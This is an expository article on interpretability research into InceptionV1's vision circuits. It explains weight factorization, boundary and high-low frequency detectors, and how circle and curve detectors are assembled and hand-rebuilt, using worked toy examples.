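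Schubert and colleagues used a version of NMF in which the channel numbers h and l can't be negative, but P and Q can. This restriction matters because P and Q are nearly mirror images, with the low-frequency factor inhibiting where the high-frequency factor excites. If negative channel numbers were allowed, a single "high minus low" factor could reproduce most of the pattern, but it would group neurons that detect opposite things.

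The computer returns as many factors as the researcher requests, so getting two back is not evidence that there are only two. Better evidence comes from a test that is independent of the weights, in which Schubert and colleagues drew textures at a range of frequencies and angles and measured each factor's response. The responses varied with frequency but little with angle, as expected if the factors represent high and low frequency in general.

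One complication is that the bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a already has a structure much like a factorization, which may make the factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. Schubert and colleagues note this and report finding similar factors in networks without such a bottleneck. Another is that channel 181 in conv2d2 already detects a contrast between textures. If the network used that contrast directly, the channel's weights to neuron 70 in mixed3a should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the channel seems to act as one more high-frequency detector, possibly because it responds more strongly to high-frequency patterns. So what a neuron seems to detect may not predict how a later neuron uses it.

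NMF also gives a quick look at unlabelled neurons. Once the input channels are reduced to three factors, one small picture per neuron can show them as red, green and blue. Petrov and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, used such pictures to show that weights in the last layer of ImageNet networks form a uniform pattern of horizontal bands. The pattern was so striking that they first suspected a bug. No individual weight was unusual, so a search for large weights would not have found the bands.

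However, a factor can itself mix unrelated things, and it is hard to follow a factor through a ReLU because each ReLU acts on a single neuron. If researchers calculate separate factors for every neuron they study, it is also hard to combine the results into a picture of the whole network.

### When opposite cases cancel

High-low frequency detectors mainly feed into boundary detectors in the next layer. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from them, by L2 norm, eight help to detect boundaries. One of these, neuron 345, responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It also receives input from detectors of edges, colour contrasts and line ends, and the high-low frequency detectors add further evidence that one object ends and another begins. Either side of the boundary can have the finer texture, and detectors for both directions strongly excite neuron 345.

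This arrangement defeats expanded weights. A simplified version has two high-low detectors, A and B, and a boundary detector, D. L is the amount of high-frequency texture on the left and R the amount on the right:

A = ReLU(L − R)

B = ReLU(R − L)

D = A + B

To calculate the expanded weight from L to D, multiply along the two paths and add. The path through A gives +1 and the path through B gives −1, for a total of 0. The total for R is also 0. According to the expanded weights, texture has no effect on D at all, which is wrong whenever the two sides differ:

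| L | R | A | B | D | D predicted from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error comes from counting paths through inactive neurons. When L is 3 and R is 1, B outputs zero, but the multiplication still subtracts its path. The same thing happens in InceptionV1 to neuron 89 in conv2d2. It strongly affects the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, but its expanded weights to neuron 345 are close to zero.

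Silent paths do not always cause such a serious error. If D were A − B, the expanded weights would be +2 for L and −2 for R. Since A − B actually equals L − R, these weights would have the right signs but be twice as large as they should be. The danger is greatest when a later neuron responds the same way to opposite cases, as boundary detectors do. Comparing the expanded weights with the ordinary weights at each step will reveal the problem, since the actual weights from A and B to D are both clearly positive.

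*Visualizing Weights* suggests several alternatives, including finding the largest gradient any input can produce, calculating the gradient for a particular image, and factoring the gradients from many images into typical cases. Averaging the gradients would not be enough. In the example, the gradient of D with respect to L is +1 when the left side has more texture and −1 when the right side does, so the average over a balanced set of photographs would again be zero.

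Another approach is to change the network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) point out that non-linear steps applied to each neuron separately create complicated interactions and make computations hard to trace through the weights. They study bilinear layers, which have no such steps and still perform competitively. Using these layers makes a new network's weights easier to analyse, but does not help with existing networks that use ReLUs, such as InceptionV1.

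### The long tail of small weights

A diagram of the largest weights leaves out what *Zoom In* calls a "long tail of smaller connections". One reason to worry about the tail, given in *Visualizing Weights*, is that some neurons respond to more than one thing.

Many small weights can also add up to a large share of the total. Suppose that six of a neuron's 256 input grids have a norm of 2 and the other 250 have a norm of 0.3. The six would stand out on any ranked list, and a diagram of them would look complete. But their squared norms add up to 24, and those of the other 250 add up to 22.5, so the diagram would leave out almost half of the total. Researchers could easily report the omitted share next to a diagram, though it would measure the size of the weights and not their effect.

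In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) asked what justifies the choice of connections in hand-drawn circuits. They took 60 randomly chosen channels from each of several networks, including AlexNet and an Inception network, and removed most of the weight grids leading to each channel. They then measured how well the channel's responses to 2,000 photographs matched the original responses. Keeping the grids that scored highest on gradient-based measures preserved the responses better than keeping the grids with the largest weights.

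Part of the reason is that a strong connection hardly matters to the target if it feeds a neuron whose only link to the target is very weak. This problem arises when a circuit spans several layers, as those in the experiment did, but not when someone ranks the direct inputs to a single neuron. The result is therefore a strong argument against tracing long paths by weight size, but a weaker one against the usual one-layer diagram.

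Ignoring all weights below a certain size may discard useful connections along with noise. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied tiny networks that have to represent more features than they have neurons. Sharing neurons creates unwanted connections between the features, which they call interference weights. In their more realistic examples, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. They describe the work as very preliminary, and nobody has shown how large the overlap is in InceptionV1.

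InceptionV1's bottlenecks might produce something similar. In the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, expanded weights outnumber actual ones by about seven to one, so training cannot set each expanded weight independently. Some of them, even large ones, may be side effects of setting others.

In 2021, *Visualizing Weights* suggested that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, might remove the problem. Later work on language models supports this for networks trained to be sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) found that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in such models than in ordinary ones with comparable prediction error. Removing a circuit's few units severely damaged performance on its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial share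 of the nonzero weights individually.

These results do not show that the small weights in an ordinary network are unnecessary, because a network trained with few connections may solve a task differently from one trained without that limit. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, using linear maps to translate between them. This is a more promising way to learn about existing networks.

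### Choosing clean examples

Published circuits tend to be the simple ones. Olah and colleagues say they chose the neurons in their hue example because the circuit was straightforward. Other neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. They also chose four neurons at 90-degree intervals to show the connection between early and late curve detectors, because the weights were clean. Choosing clean examples is sensible in an article that explains an idea, but readers can't tell from them how well the idea fits the rest of the network. Olah and colleagues also warn that one neuron in a family may be wired slightly differently, which someone who assumes perfect symmetry would miss.

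The Circuits team made this easier to check by publishing interactive diagrams of the early layers. Clicking on a neuron shows its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layer before, so readers can see inputs that the accompanying text does not mention. Choosing channels at random is a stricter safeguard. Hamblin and colleagues did this and found that some channels kept nearly the same responses after losing almost all of their incoming paths, while others deteriorated quickly. Channels that depend on many connections are hard to show in a diagram, so articles about circuits probably underrepresent them.

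### Large weights that do little

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a weight's size can be a poor measure of its effect on real data. They calculated expanded weights throughout a small model that predicts the next piece of a text. The largest direct weight from the piece "IN" favoured "utions" as the next piece, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

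Turner and colleagues then removed expanded weights in order of their estimated effect on the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, while removing weights in order of size did far worse. Some large weights were still informative, such as those linking a feature for Chinese text to sensible continuations. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample improved the model's predictions on average. The model was a language model with a single layer, but its expanded weights come from the same kind of multiplication through a narrow layer as those of InceptionV1.

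Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, found a similar gap in three vision transformers. They calculated the weights between learned features and noticed that some large weights connect features that are rarely active together, so they multiplied each weight by the proportion of cases in which both features fire. A weight of 3 between features that fire together 1% of the time then counts for 0.03, and a weight of 0.5 between features that fire together 20% of the time counts for 0.1.

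They tested the ranking by replacing the ten most important features for a category with their average values. In CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, accuracy on 50 categories fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the features were chosen by raw weights, and to 0.22 when they were chosen by adjusted weights. Choosing by joint activity alone gave 0.50, so the weights did add information. Removing random features raised accuracy to 0.66, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little here, but the gap between 0.48 and 0.22 is much larger. The other two networks showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

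The adjustment can understate inhibition. A strong negative weight may keep the later neuron at zero whenever the earlier one fires. The two will then seldom be active together, so effective inhibition produces a small adjusted weight. Overlooking inhibition would be a serious mistake for neuron 314 in mixed3b, which detects double boundaries. Some high-low frequency detectors strongly inhibit it where the object should continue without a break, and those connections help define the shape it responds to.

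## How a circle detector is assembled from curve detectors

Cammarata and colleagues note in *Curve Detectors* that a circle contains a curve of every orientation. Each curve has its own place on the circle. The top is an arch, the bottom is a bowl, and the curves in between change gradually from one to the other. A neuron can therefore detect circles by adding up the outputs of curve detectors, as long as it counts each one only where that curve would lie on the circle. It should count arches near the top of its window and bowls near the bottom.

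If the same arcs swap sides, with the bowl at the top and the arch at the bottom, every curve bends away from the centre. The Circuits researchers call a neuron that responds to this pattern an evolute detector, after the evolute of an ellipse, a four-pointed star whose sides bow inwards. Circle and evolute detectors can use the same curve detectors as inputs and differ only in where the excitatory weights are.

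### A toy circle detector

A toy example, much simpler than anything in InceptionV1, shows the arithmetic. The circle detector's window is a 3 × 3 grid whose eight outer squares form a ring. Each of these eight positions has eight curve detectors, each of which outputs 1 for its own arc and 0 otherwise. The arcs are named for their places on a circle, so the top arc is shaped like an arch and the bottom arc like a bowl. At each position, the circle detector has a weight of +1 for the matching arc, −1 for the opposite arc (for example, the bottom arc at the top position) and 0 for the other six. Its bias is −4.

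A full circle puts a matching arc at all eight positions, so the total is 8 − 4 = 4 and the neuron fires. Half a circle gives 4 − 4 = 0. Moving each of the eight arcs to the opposite side gives −8 − 4 = −12. Flipping the signs of the weights but keeping the bias at −4 turns the neuron into an evolute detector.

| Picture | Matching arcs | Opposite arcs | Circle detector before ReLU | Evolute detector before ReLU |
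|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circle | 8 | 0 | 4 | −12 |
| Circle with a quarter missing | 6 | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| Half circle | 4 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| Arcs on opposite sides | 0 | 8 | −12 | 4 |
| Every arc at every position | 8 | 8 | −4 | −4 |

The last row represents a busy texture, such as a tangle of wire, with arcs of every orientation all over it. The negative weights matter most here, because without them the texture would score 8 − 4 = 4, as much as a clean circle. The bias alone would keep the evolute pattern's score below zero and the neuron inactive. Such inhibition is realistic. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues) describes how early curve detectors excite a later curve detector of similar orientation at every point along its arc, while those of the opposite orientation inhibit it there.

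In a circuit diagram, the toy model's weights would appear as one small grid per curve detector. The grid for the top arc has +1 in the middle of the top row and −1 in the middle of the bottom row, because the bottom of a circle curves the opposite way. For the next arc clockwise, +1 is in the top right corner and −1 is in the bottom left. For each further arc, the pair moves one more square clockwise around the edge.

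To tell a circle from an evolute, a detector has to weight each arc by the combination of its position and orientation. Both patterns contain one arc in each of the eight orientations, so weights that depended only on orientation would give both the same total. Weights that depended only on position would also give equal totals, because both patterns have one arc at each position.

Like any weighted sum, the toy model also can't always distinguish a few strong inputs from many weaker ones. If half a circle makes its four curve detectors output 2 instead of 1, the total is 8 − 4 = 4, the same as for a complete circle at ordinary strength. The outputs of real curve detectors vary much more than this because they depend on how well an arc fits. A neuron with this wiring therefore responds to a large amount of suitably placed arc, whether or not the circle is complete.

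### Small, medium and large

In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues show this circuit in three places in InceptionV1. Tiny curve detectors in conv2d2 feed a small circle detector in mixed3a. Curve detectors in mixed3a feed a medium-sized evolute detector in mixed3b, and curve detectors in mixed3b feed both a large circle detector and a large evolute detector in mixed4a. The same general pattern of weights appears at each size.

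The reuse makes sense because the weights specify positions relative to the centre of a window, not the number of pixels each step covers. A step in mixed4a covers twice as many pixels as one in mixed3b, so if the earlier curve detectors also respond to larger arcs, the same ring of weights detects a larger circle.

Besides its inputs from curve detectors, one small circle detector in mixed3a has a strong connection from a primitive circle detector in conv2d2, the only circle detector in that layer. If the mixed3a neuron mostly passed on and refined this earlier signal, it would fire for circles even if its curve inputs contributed little. The weights show that both routes exist, but not how much each contributes on photographs.

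The primitive circle detector takes its inputs from complex Gabor detectors rather than curve detectors, because the first curve detectors appear in the same layer, conv2d2. Complex Gabor detectors respond to an edge at a certain angle, largely regardless of its exact position or which side is darker. The edge of a circle is perpendicular to any line drawn outwards from the centre, called a normal. Olah and colleagues show that early edge detectors excite the circle detector wherever their edges are perpendicular to the normal. Detectors for edges parallel to the normal excite a companion neuron, which therefore responds to lines that radiate from the centre.

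Edges carry less information than curves. A horizontal edge looks the same after a 180-degree turn, but an arch becomes a bowl. In the toy example, the evolute pattern has the same tangent as the circle at all eight positions, so eight edge detectors would give both patterns the same score. A finer grid could separate them, because the arcs of an evolute soon leave the ring. Curve detectors separate them directly because each one also detects which way the line bends.

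The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a, which supply the small circle detector and the medium evolute detector, have echoes, which are weaker responses to curves facing the opposite way. If an echo were a quarter as strong as the main response, a toy circle detector with only positive weights would receive +2 from an evolute pattern instead of 0. With negative weights included, it would receive 2 − 8 = −6, so inhibition from the opposite arc also helps to counteract echoes. The large detectors in mixed4a need this inhibition less because their inputs from mixed3b have no echoes.

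### Why the weights rotate

The regular turning of the weight grids is an example of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has a matching effect on its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is a picture, g is a transformation such as a rotation, and f(x) could be the list of outputs from the ten curve detectors of mixed3b at one position. Suppose the outputs, in order of orientation, are 3, 9, 3 and then seven zeros. After the picture turns by a tenth of a circle around that position, they should be 0, 3, 9, 3 and then six zeros. The numbers are the same, but each has moved one place along the list. For a circle detector, turning the picture should leave the output unchanged, which is called invariance.

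Equivariance in the neurons has a counterpart in the weights. If T is the transformation and a and b are an earlier and a later neuron, then:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The weight between two neurons should equal the weight between their transformed versions. Convolution guarantees this for shifts across the image. Some architectures also enforce it for rotations, but InceptionV1 does not, so any rotational symmetry in its weights came from training.

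In the curve-to-circle circuit, a is a curve detector at one position and b is the circle detector. Rotation moves the curve detector around the ring and turns it into the next member of the family, but it leaves the circle detector unchanged, so T(b) = b. The weight from the top arc at the top must therefore equal the weight from the top right arc at the top right. In the toy example, the equation reduces 72 weights (eight arcs at nine positions, counting the centre) to the nine in a single grid, because the other seven grids are rotated copies of it.

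The equation follows from requiring the circle detector to ignore rotation. Let c(p, θ) be the output of the curve detector for orientation θ at position p, and W(p, θ) its weight into the circle detector. The detector's total, apart from the bias, is:

Σ W(p, θ) × c(p, θ)

When the picture turns by one step, activity at position p and orientation θ moves to the next position, p′, and the next orientation, θ′. The total becomes:

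Σ W(p′, θ′) × c(p, θ)

If the two totals are equal for every pattern of activity, they are equal when only one curve detector is active. Each W(p′, θ′) must then equal the corresponding W(p, θ), which is the equation above. The condition on a trained network is looser, because photographs don't produce every pattern and the ReLU turns all negative totals into zero, so two negative totals can differ without changing the output.

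A neuron could detect complete circles without even weights. Suppose the toy model had weights of +2 for matching arcs at four neighbouring positions across the top and 0 at the other four. A full circle would still score 8 − 4 = 4, but the upper half alone would also score 4, and the lower half −4. The imbalance therefore matters only for incomplete circles. Photographs contain many of these, in many orientations, which is presumably why training evens out the weights. The rotating pattern is thus a finding about InceptionV1 that could not have been deduced from the fact that the neuron fires for circles.

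Olah and colleagues also compare circuits that combine a family of rotated detectors into one rotation-invariant neuron with circuits that do the reverse, such as the one behind the high-low frequency detectors. The weights have the same pattern in both cases, with inputs and outputs swapped.

The equality can't be exact in InceptionV1, because a square grid of weights fits onto itself only when rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, while neighbouring members of a ten-member family should be 36 degrees apart. The actual orientations are also unevenly spaced, and some families have what Olah and colleagues call holes, where a transformed neuron is missing. Changes of scale fit the formal definition less well than rotations do, because the larger versions of a circle detector usually lie in later layers and the series ends after a few sizes, whereas repeated rotation eventually returns a detector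 to its original orientation.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tested for this kind of symmetry automatically. The method trains a small network to take mixed3b's activity for a picture and predict the layer's activity for 32 versions of that picture, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. Each learned feature has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version, and comparing the blocks shows how far the feature must rotate before it repeats. Curve features repeated only after 360 degrees, while a line feature repeated after 180. The same difference lets curves, but not edges, separate the toy's circle from its evolute. The test could also identify a circle feature, whose blocks should be nearly alike for all rotations, but Gorton's published comparison covers three features that range from curved to straight.

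### Gaps in the ring

The curve family in mixed3b has gaps in its coverage, so a large circle detector that used only the ten recognised curve detectors would get little excitation from some parts of the ring. Double curve neurons, which respond to two orientations, could supply some of the missing excitation.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* examined one of these, neuron 359 of mixed3b, with a sparse autoencoder. The neuron contributed mainly to three features, two of them ordinary curve detectors and the third another double curve detector. To test whether the double feature was a failure of the method, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, which pushes them towards using fewer features at once. As the penalty rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This suggests that neuron 359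 carries two separate curve features.

Such a neuron is hard to use in a circle detector. Suppose it responds to both the top arc and the right-hand arc of a circle. The circle detector needs a positive weight from it at the top and another at the right, but then a right-hand arc at the top also adds to the total, although no circle has one there. Other inputs have to cancel this error. A diagram that includes only curve detectors that respond to a single arc leaves out this neuron and the inputs that correct for it, even if both have sizeable weights.

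*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that separate curve detectors, whether neurons or autoencoder features, are fragments of one continuous object. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction. The paper's block-sparse featurizer gives each feature a group of directions, so the feature can vary in kind as well as in strength. In InceptionV1, a single 16-dimensional block stayed active for curves of every orientation and represented each curve's orientation as a position on a closed loop. The paper attributes the large number of separate curve features found by sparse autoencoders to the method rather than to the network.

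Fel and colleagues then drew curves at all orientations and split the block's response into waves. A wave with one cycle per full turn accounted for 59% of the variance, one with two cycles for 18%, and one with three cycles for 12%. Fel and colleagues associate the two-cycle wave with the neurons whose responses Olah and colleagues had found to repeat after 180 degrees.

Fel and colleagues studied curves, not circles, but their result has implications for circle detectors. At any point on the ring, an evolute's arc is a circle's arc rotated by 180 degrees. This rotation flips the sign of waves that repeat an odd number of times per turn and leaves the even ones unchanged. A circle detector can therefore distinguish the two patterns only through the odd waves, which include the 59% and 12% components. The twice-per-turn wave gives the direction of the tangent, which is the only information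 the early edge detectors supply.

If Fel and colleagues are right, describing the circle detector as adding up ten curve detectors is a rather arbitrary way to divide up what it does. The arithmetic is unaffected, since the network still multiplies each neuron's output by a weight. But a weighted sum over neurons that all read from the same loop is also a function of position on the loop, and the equivariance equation requires that function to rotate as position around the ring changes.

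### The published evidence for the circle

Olah and colleagues' evidence for these circuits consists of diagrams. Each one shows feature visualizations of the curve detectors and of the circle or evolute detector, with the grids of weights between them. The strong weights lie where the geometry requires, and they rotate with the curves. This is good evidence about the wiring, particularly because the pattern recurs in several layers. A ring of correctly placed arcs is very unlikely to appear in the weights three times if it has nothing to do with circles.

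There is much less evidence about how circle detectors behave than there is for curve detectors. The article does not report responses to drawn circles of different sizes, or to circles with pieces missing. It includes no hand-labelled photographs from across the range of activation, and does not measure how much of the circle detectors' total input comes from curves. Nor did Olah and colleagues report an ablation test, which would remove the curve inputs to see whether the response to circles disappears.

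Another difficulty is that the evidence for what curve detectors detect partly depends on what circle detectors detect, and vice versa. *Zoom In* argues that curve detectors detect curves in part because the neurons that use their output, such as circle and spiral detectors, use it in the expected way. This argument works only if there are other grounds for calling those neurons circle and spiral detectors. The circularity does little harm to the case for curve detectors, which has ample independent support from drawn curves and rotated photographs. The case for circle detectors relies more heavily on their feature visualizations and on the wiring itself.

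The label matters most in mixed4a, which contains both the large circle detector and neuron 4a:406, which detects the rims of cups and pans. The large circle detector could also respond most strongly to particular objects, such as wheels or plates, and its weights from curve detectors might look much the same even if it did.

Later work on other architectures has also focused on curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a circuit from colour contrasts to lines, then to a curve, and finally to a more complex feature for upper-half curves. The steps resemble those in InceptionV1, but the circuit ends with an arc rather than a full circle.

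### A circle detector taken apart in AlexNet

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Hamblin and colleagues, who examined neuron 53 in the fourth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. The neuron's visualization and the photographs that activate it most suggest that it detects concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues asked whether it combines simpler curves, and whether it needs different curves for circles of different sizes.

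The experiment used quarter-circle arcs and varied their radius and their direction from the centre. The neuron responded positively to most arcs, and its response rose and fell regularly as either quantity changed. In the toy model, by contrast, a quarter circle contains only two matching arcs and scores 2 − 4 = −2. The AlexNet neuron has a lower threshold and will respond to a fragment. The experiment did not measure how the response grows as more of the circle appears, so it does not show whether the responses to fragments simply add up.

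Hamblin and colleagues then chose one arc that excited the neuron strongly and removed most of the weight grids leading to the neuron, keeping those that mattered most for that arc. The reduced network still responded to arcs of other sizes in the same direction, but no longer to arcs in other directions. When they started from an arc in a different direction, the reduced network responded only to arcs in that direction. The two reduced networks shared fewer than 10% of their weight grids.

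This is what we would expect from a neuron that combines separate detectors for separate parts of a ring. It is stronger evidence than a diagram of weights because the researchers changed the network and measured the effect. The sharing across sizes also fits, since a detector for concentric circles should accept arcs at several distances from the centre. But the experiment identifies sets of weight grids and does not establish that the neurons between them are curve detectors. Short lines at suitable angles could produce the same separation, as they do for the earliest circle detector in InceptionV1.

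The team also replaced the arcs with right-angled corners. The neuron's response was negative at every size and angle tested, even though a corner touches the corresponding arc at both ends and so might have excited the neuron a little. Inhibition appears to make the neuron selective for circles over squares. The toy model does not cover this distinction because its negative weights apply only to opposite arcs.

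When Hamblin and colleagues kept only the grids that mattered for one corner, the reduced network still inhibited the neuron when that corner was turned by 90 degrees. They suggest this is because the inhibition comes from line detectors. When a right angle turns by 90 degrees, its sides still lie in the same two directions and only one side has effectively moved, and convolution applies the same line detectors at every position.

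## Following the curves back to the pixels and rebuilding them by hand

Circle detectors get their inputs from curve detectors, which get theirs from simpler detectors in earlier layers. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are only five layers from the pixels, counting mixed3b itself, so a person can follow every step. *Curve Circuits* describes this pathway and how the researchers tested it, by writing the weights of a second network by hand and comparing its curve detectors with the learned ones.

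Each detector responds to a larger piece of the picture than the one before. The widths below follow from the window sizes and the pooling steps between layers.

| Layer | Detectors on the pathway | Width of picture covered |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Edges at an exact position (Gabor filters) | 7 pixels |
| conv2d1 | Edges at a rough position (complex Gabor detectors) | 11 pixels |
| conv2d2 | Lines and tiny curves | 19 pixels |
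| mixed3a | Early curves | 43 pixels |
| mixed3b | Full curves | 75 pixels |

### From pixels to edges

Most neurons in conv2d0 detect either a contrast between two colours or an edge. The weights of the edge detectors resemble Gabor filters, which are patches of alternating positive and negative stripes that fade out towards the sides. A simple version of the formula is:

G(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) × cos(2πu / λ + φ)

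Here u is the distance across the stripes and v is the distance along them. The parameter σ sets the size of the patch, λ sets the width of one light-dark cycle, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. Light on the positive stripes excites the neuron, and light on the negative stripes inhibits it.

A single filter is therefore sensitive to the exact position of an edge. If a striped pattern moves by half a cycle, the light falls on the negative stripes and the ReLU turns the negative total into zero. But Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, and in conv2d1 both members of a pair excite the same complex Gabor detector. If one filter's total is s and its partner's is −s, their outputs add up to:

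ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|

This sum is the same whichever side of the edge is darker. It still falls to zero when the pattern is a quarter of a cycle out of place, but a second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, can respond there. For a striped pattern shifted by an angle δ, the four outputs add up to |cos δ| + |sin δ|, which stays between 1 and about 1.41. One filter alone would output zero for half of all shifts. The learned weights are less regular, but the principle is the same.

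The layer conv2d1 has a 1 × 1 window, so each of these connections is a single weight with no spatial pattern. *Curve Detectors* reports that inhibition comes from conv2d0 detectors for lines perpendicular to the edge. A horizontal edge detector therefore fires less on a mesh or a weave, where vertical lines cross the horizontal ones.

### From edges to lines

Spatial arrangement matters again in conv2d2, which has 3 × 3 windows. About a quarter of its neurons detect lines. A horizontal line detector gets its excitation from horizontal edge detectors side by side across the middle of the window.

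It also has to tell a single line from a repeating texture, such as corduroy. According to *Curve Detectors*, line and curve detectors seem to do this by letting parallel lines on either side weakly inhibit them. Suppose the three positions in the middle row have weights of +1 and the other six have weights of −0.5. A single line then scores 3, while a texture that activates the edge detectors at all nine positions scores 3 − 3 = 0.

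The same requirement may explain combing, the tendency of curve detectors to respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve. Suppose a detector for perpendicular edges excites the curve detector from a position beside the curve. A line parallel to the curve at that position inhibits the perpendicular detector, so the curve detector loses some excitation. Because the perpendicular detector's output can't fall below zero, the curve detector can lose only what that detector was contributing. If the contribution was 2, the loss is at most 2, whereas a direct weight of −1 from a line detector with an activation of 10 would subtract 10. This arrangement gives the curve detector mild, capped inhibition without extra neurons, but also makes it respond to perpendicular lines. *Curve Detectors* presents this as one of several possible explanations.

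### Adding colour to a line

Line detectors also use colour. A line often marks the border between two surfaces, which often differ in colour, so a colour difference between its two sides is further evidence for the line. Olah and colleagues' article on equivariance shows how colour contrast detectors supply this evidence. Horizontal colour boundaries, such as red above green, excite a horizontal line detector, and vertical ones inhibit it. The reverse is true for a vertical line detector.

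The hues make no difference. Red above green, green above red and blue above yellow all excite the horizontal line detector. Turning the picture by 90 degrees, however, changes which line detector fires.

Expanded weights would hide this circuit, because the paths from opposite colour contrasts cancel, as they do for the boundary detectors.

The circuit also helps explain why the optimised image for 3b:379 has contrasting colours on the two sides of its curve. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that a line detector fires more for any difference in colour across the line, so an image made to maximise its firing will have strong colour contrast there.

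### From lines to early curves

A few tiny curve detectors, assembled from short edge segments, appear in conv2d2 alongside the lines. *Curve Detectors* distinguishes two types. Concentric curve detectors respond to several nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii, and the researchers think this partly explains why later curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii. Combed edge detectors respond to a line with several smaller lines sticking out of it at right angles. They also feed later curve detectors and are another source of combing.

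More conventional curve detectors appear in mixed3a. The line detectors in conv2d2 excite them wherever the line is tangent to the curve, meaning it runs in the same direction as the curve at that point. For an arch, these are lines that slope upwards (/) on the left, horizontal lines in the middle and lines that slope downwards (\\) on the right.

A bowl has the same horizontal line in the middle as an arch, but its two slopes are reversed. On a grid too coarse to show that a bowl's ends are higher than its centre, an arch detector with three weights of +1 would score 3 for an arch and 1 for a bowl. This response to the bowl could be one source of the echoes in conv2d2 and mixed3a. Adding weights of −1 for the wrong slope on each side would lower the bowl's score from 1 to −1, so curve detectors with echoes presumably have too little of this inhibition.

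### From early curves to full curves

The curve detectors of mixed3b get most of their input from the early curve detectors and line detectors of mixed3a. *Zoom In* (Olah et al.) examines the connection between one early curve detector and one full curve detector with the same orientation. Multiplied out through the bottleneck, the weights between them form a 5 × 5 grid. The strong positive weights form an arc with the same shape and orientation as the curve that the full detector responds to, and the weights around the arc are zero or slightly negative. The early detector therefore excites the full detector from any point along the arc, and has little effect or slightly inhibits it from elsewhere.

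The same pattern holds for every pair with similar orientations. When the two orientations differ slightly, the weights are often larger towards one end of the arc. This makes sense because a curve's direction changes along its length, so a slightly rotated early detector fits one end better than the other. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so they inhibit the full detector at the same positions where the matching ones excite it.

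A calculation at one position on the arc shows the effect of inhibition. Suppose the full detector responds to arches, and each early detector outputs 1 for its own curve, 0.25 for the opposite curve (the echo) and 0.4 for a straight edge. The full detector weights the early arch detector by +1 and the early bowl detector by −1.

| Piece of picture at this position | Early arch detector | Early bowl detector | Total without inhibition | Total with inhibition |
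|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Straight edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bowl | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The numbers are invented, but their order matches the responses of 3b:379 to photographs. The inhibition would also explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes even though their inputs do.

A negative bias could also remove the echo, but it could remove faint arches too. With a bias of −0.5 and no inhibition, the bowl and the straight edge would both fall below zero, and so would a faint arch that made the early arch detector output only 0.4. With inhibition instead of the bias, the faint arch would score 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and still count. Unlike a fixed bias, inhibition from the opposite curve grows and shrinks with the strength of the picture.

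### How rotation shortens the work

In the article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues show the weight grids between four early and four full curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. The pattern is hard to see in a table of all 16 grids, but clear when each full detector appears beside only two early ones, one with the same orientation and one with the opposite. From one full detector to the next, the excitatory input changes to the next early detector, and the arcs of positive and negative weights both turn by 90 degrees.

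In the circuit for circles, rotation changed the curve detector but not the circle detector. Here it changes the neurons at both ends, so the weights depend on the difference between their orientations. If both layers had ten evenly spaced curve detectors, there would be 100 grids with 2,500 weights between them. But there are only ten possible differences in orientation, so understanding ten grids, with 250 weights, would be enough to work out the other 90 by rotating them, provided that no neuron was wired differently from the rest of its family.

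Lines and edges also come in rotated families, so symmetry simplifies every step. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and symmetry reduces what a person has to understand by about 50 times, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 numbers. Convolution already provides a larger reduction, since the network uses the same weights at all 784 positions of the mixed3b grid. Olah and colleagues hope that building rotation into networks as well could make early vision about another ten times simpler to study.

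### Writing the weights by hand

An explanation read off a diagram can seem complete even when it is missing an essential step. To guard against this, the researchers wrote a network based on the explanation, then checked whether the network detected curves. Olah made the first version, and Cammarata expanded it for *Curve Circuits*.

Olah described the method in the 2020 talk. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the first edge filters up to the curve detectors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described starting with every weight at zero, so nothing from training remained. Such a program can be fairly short because it can take a pattern specified for one orientation and rotate it for the others.

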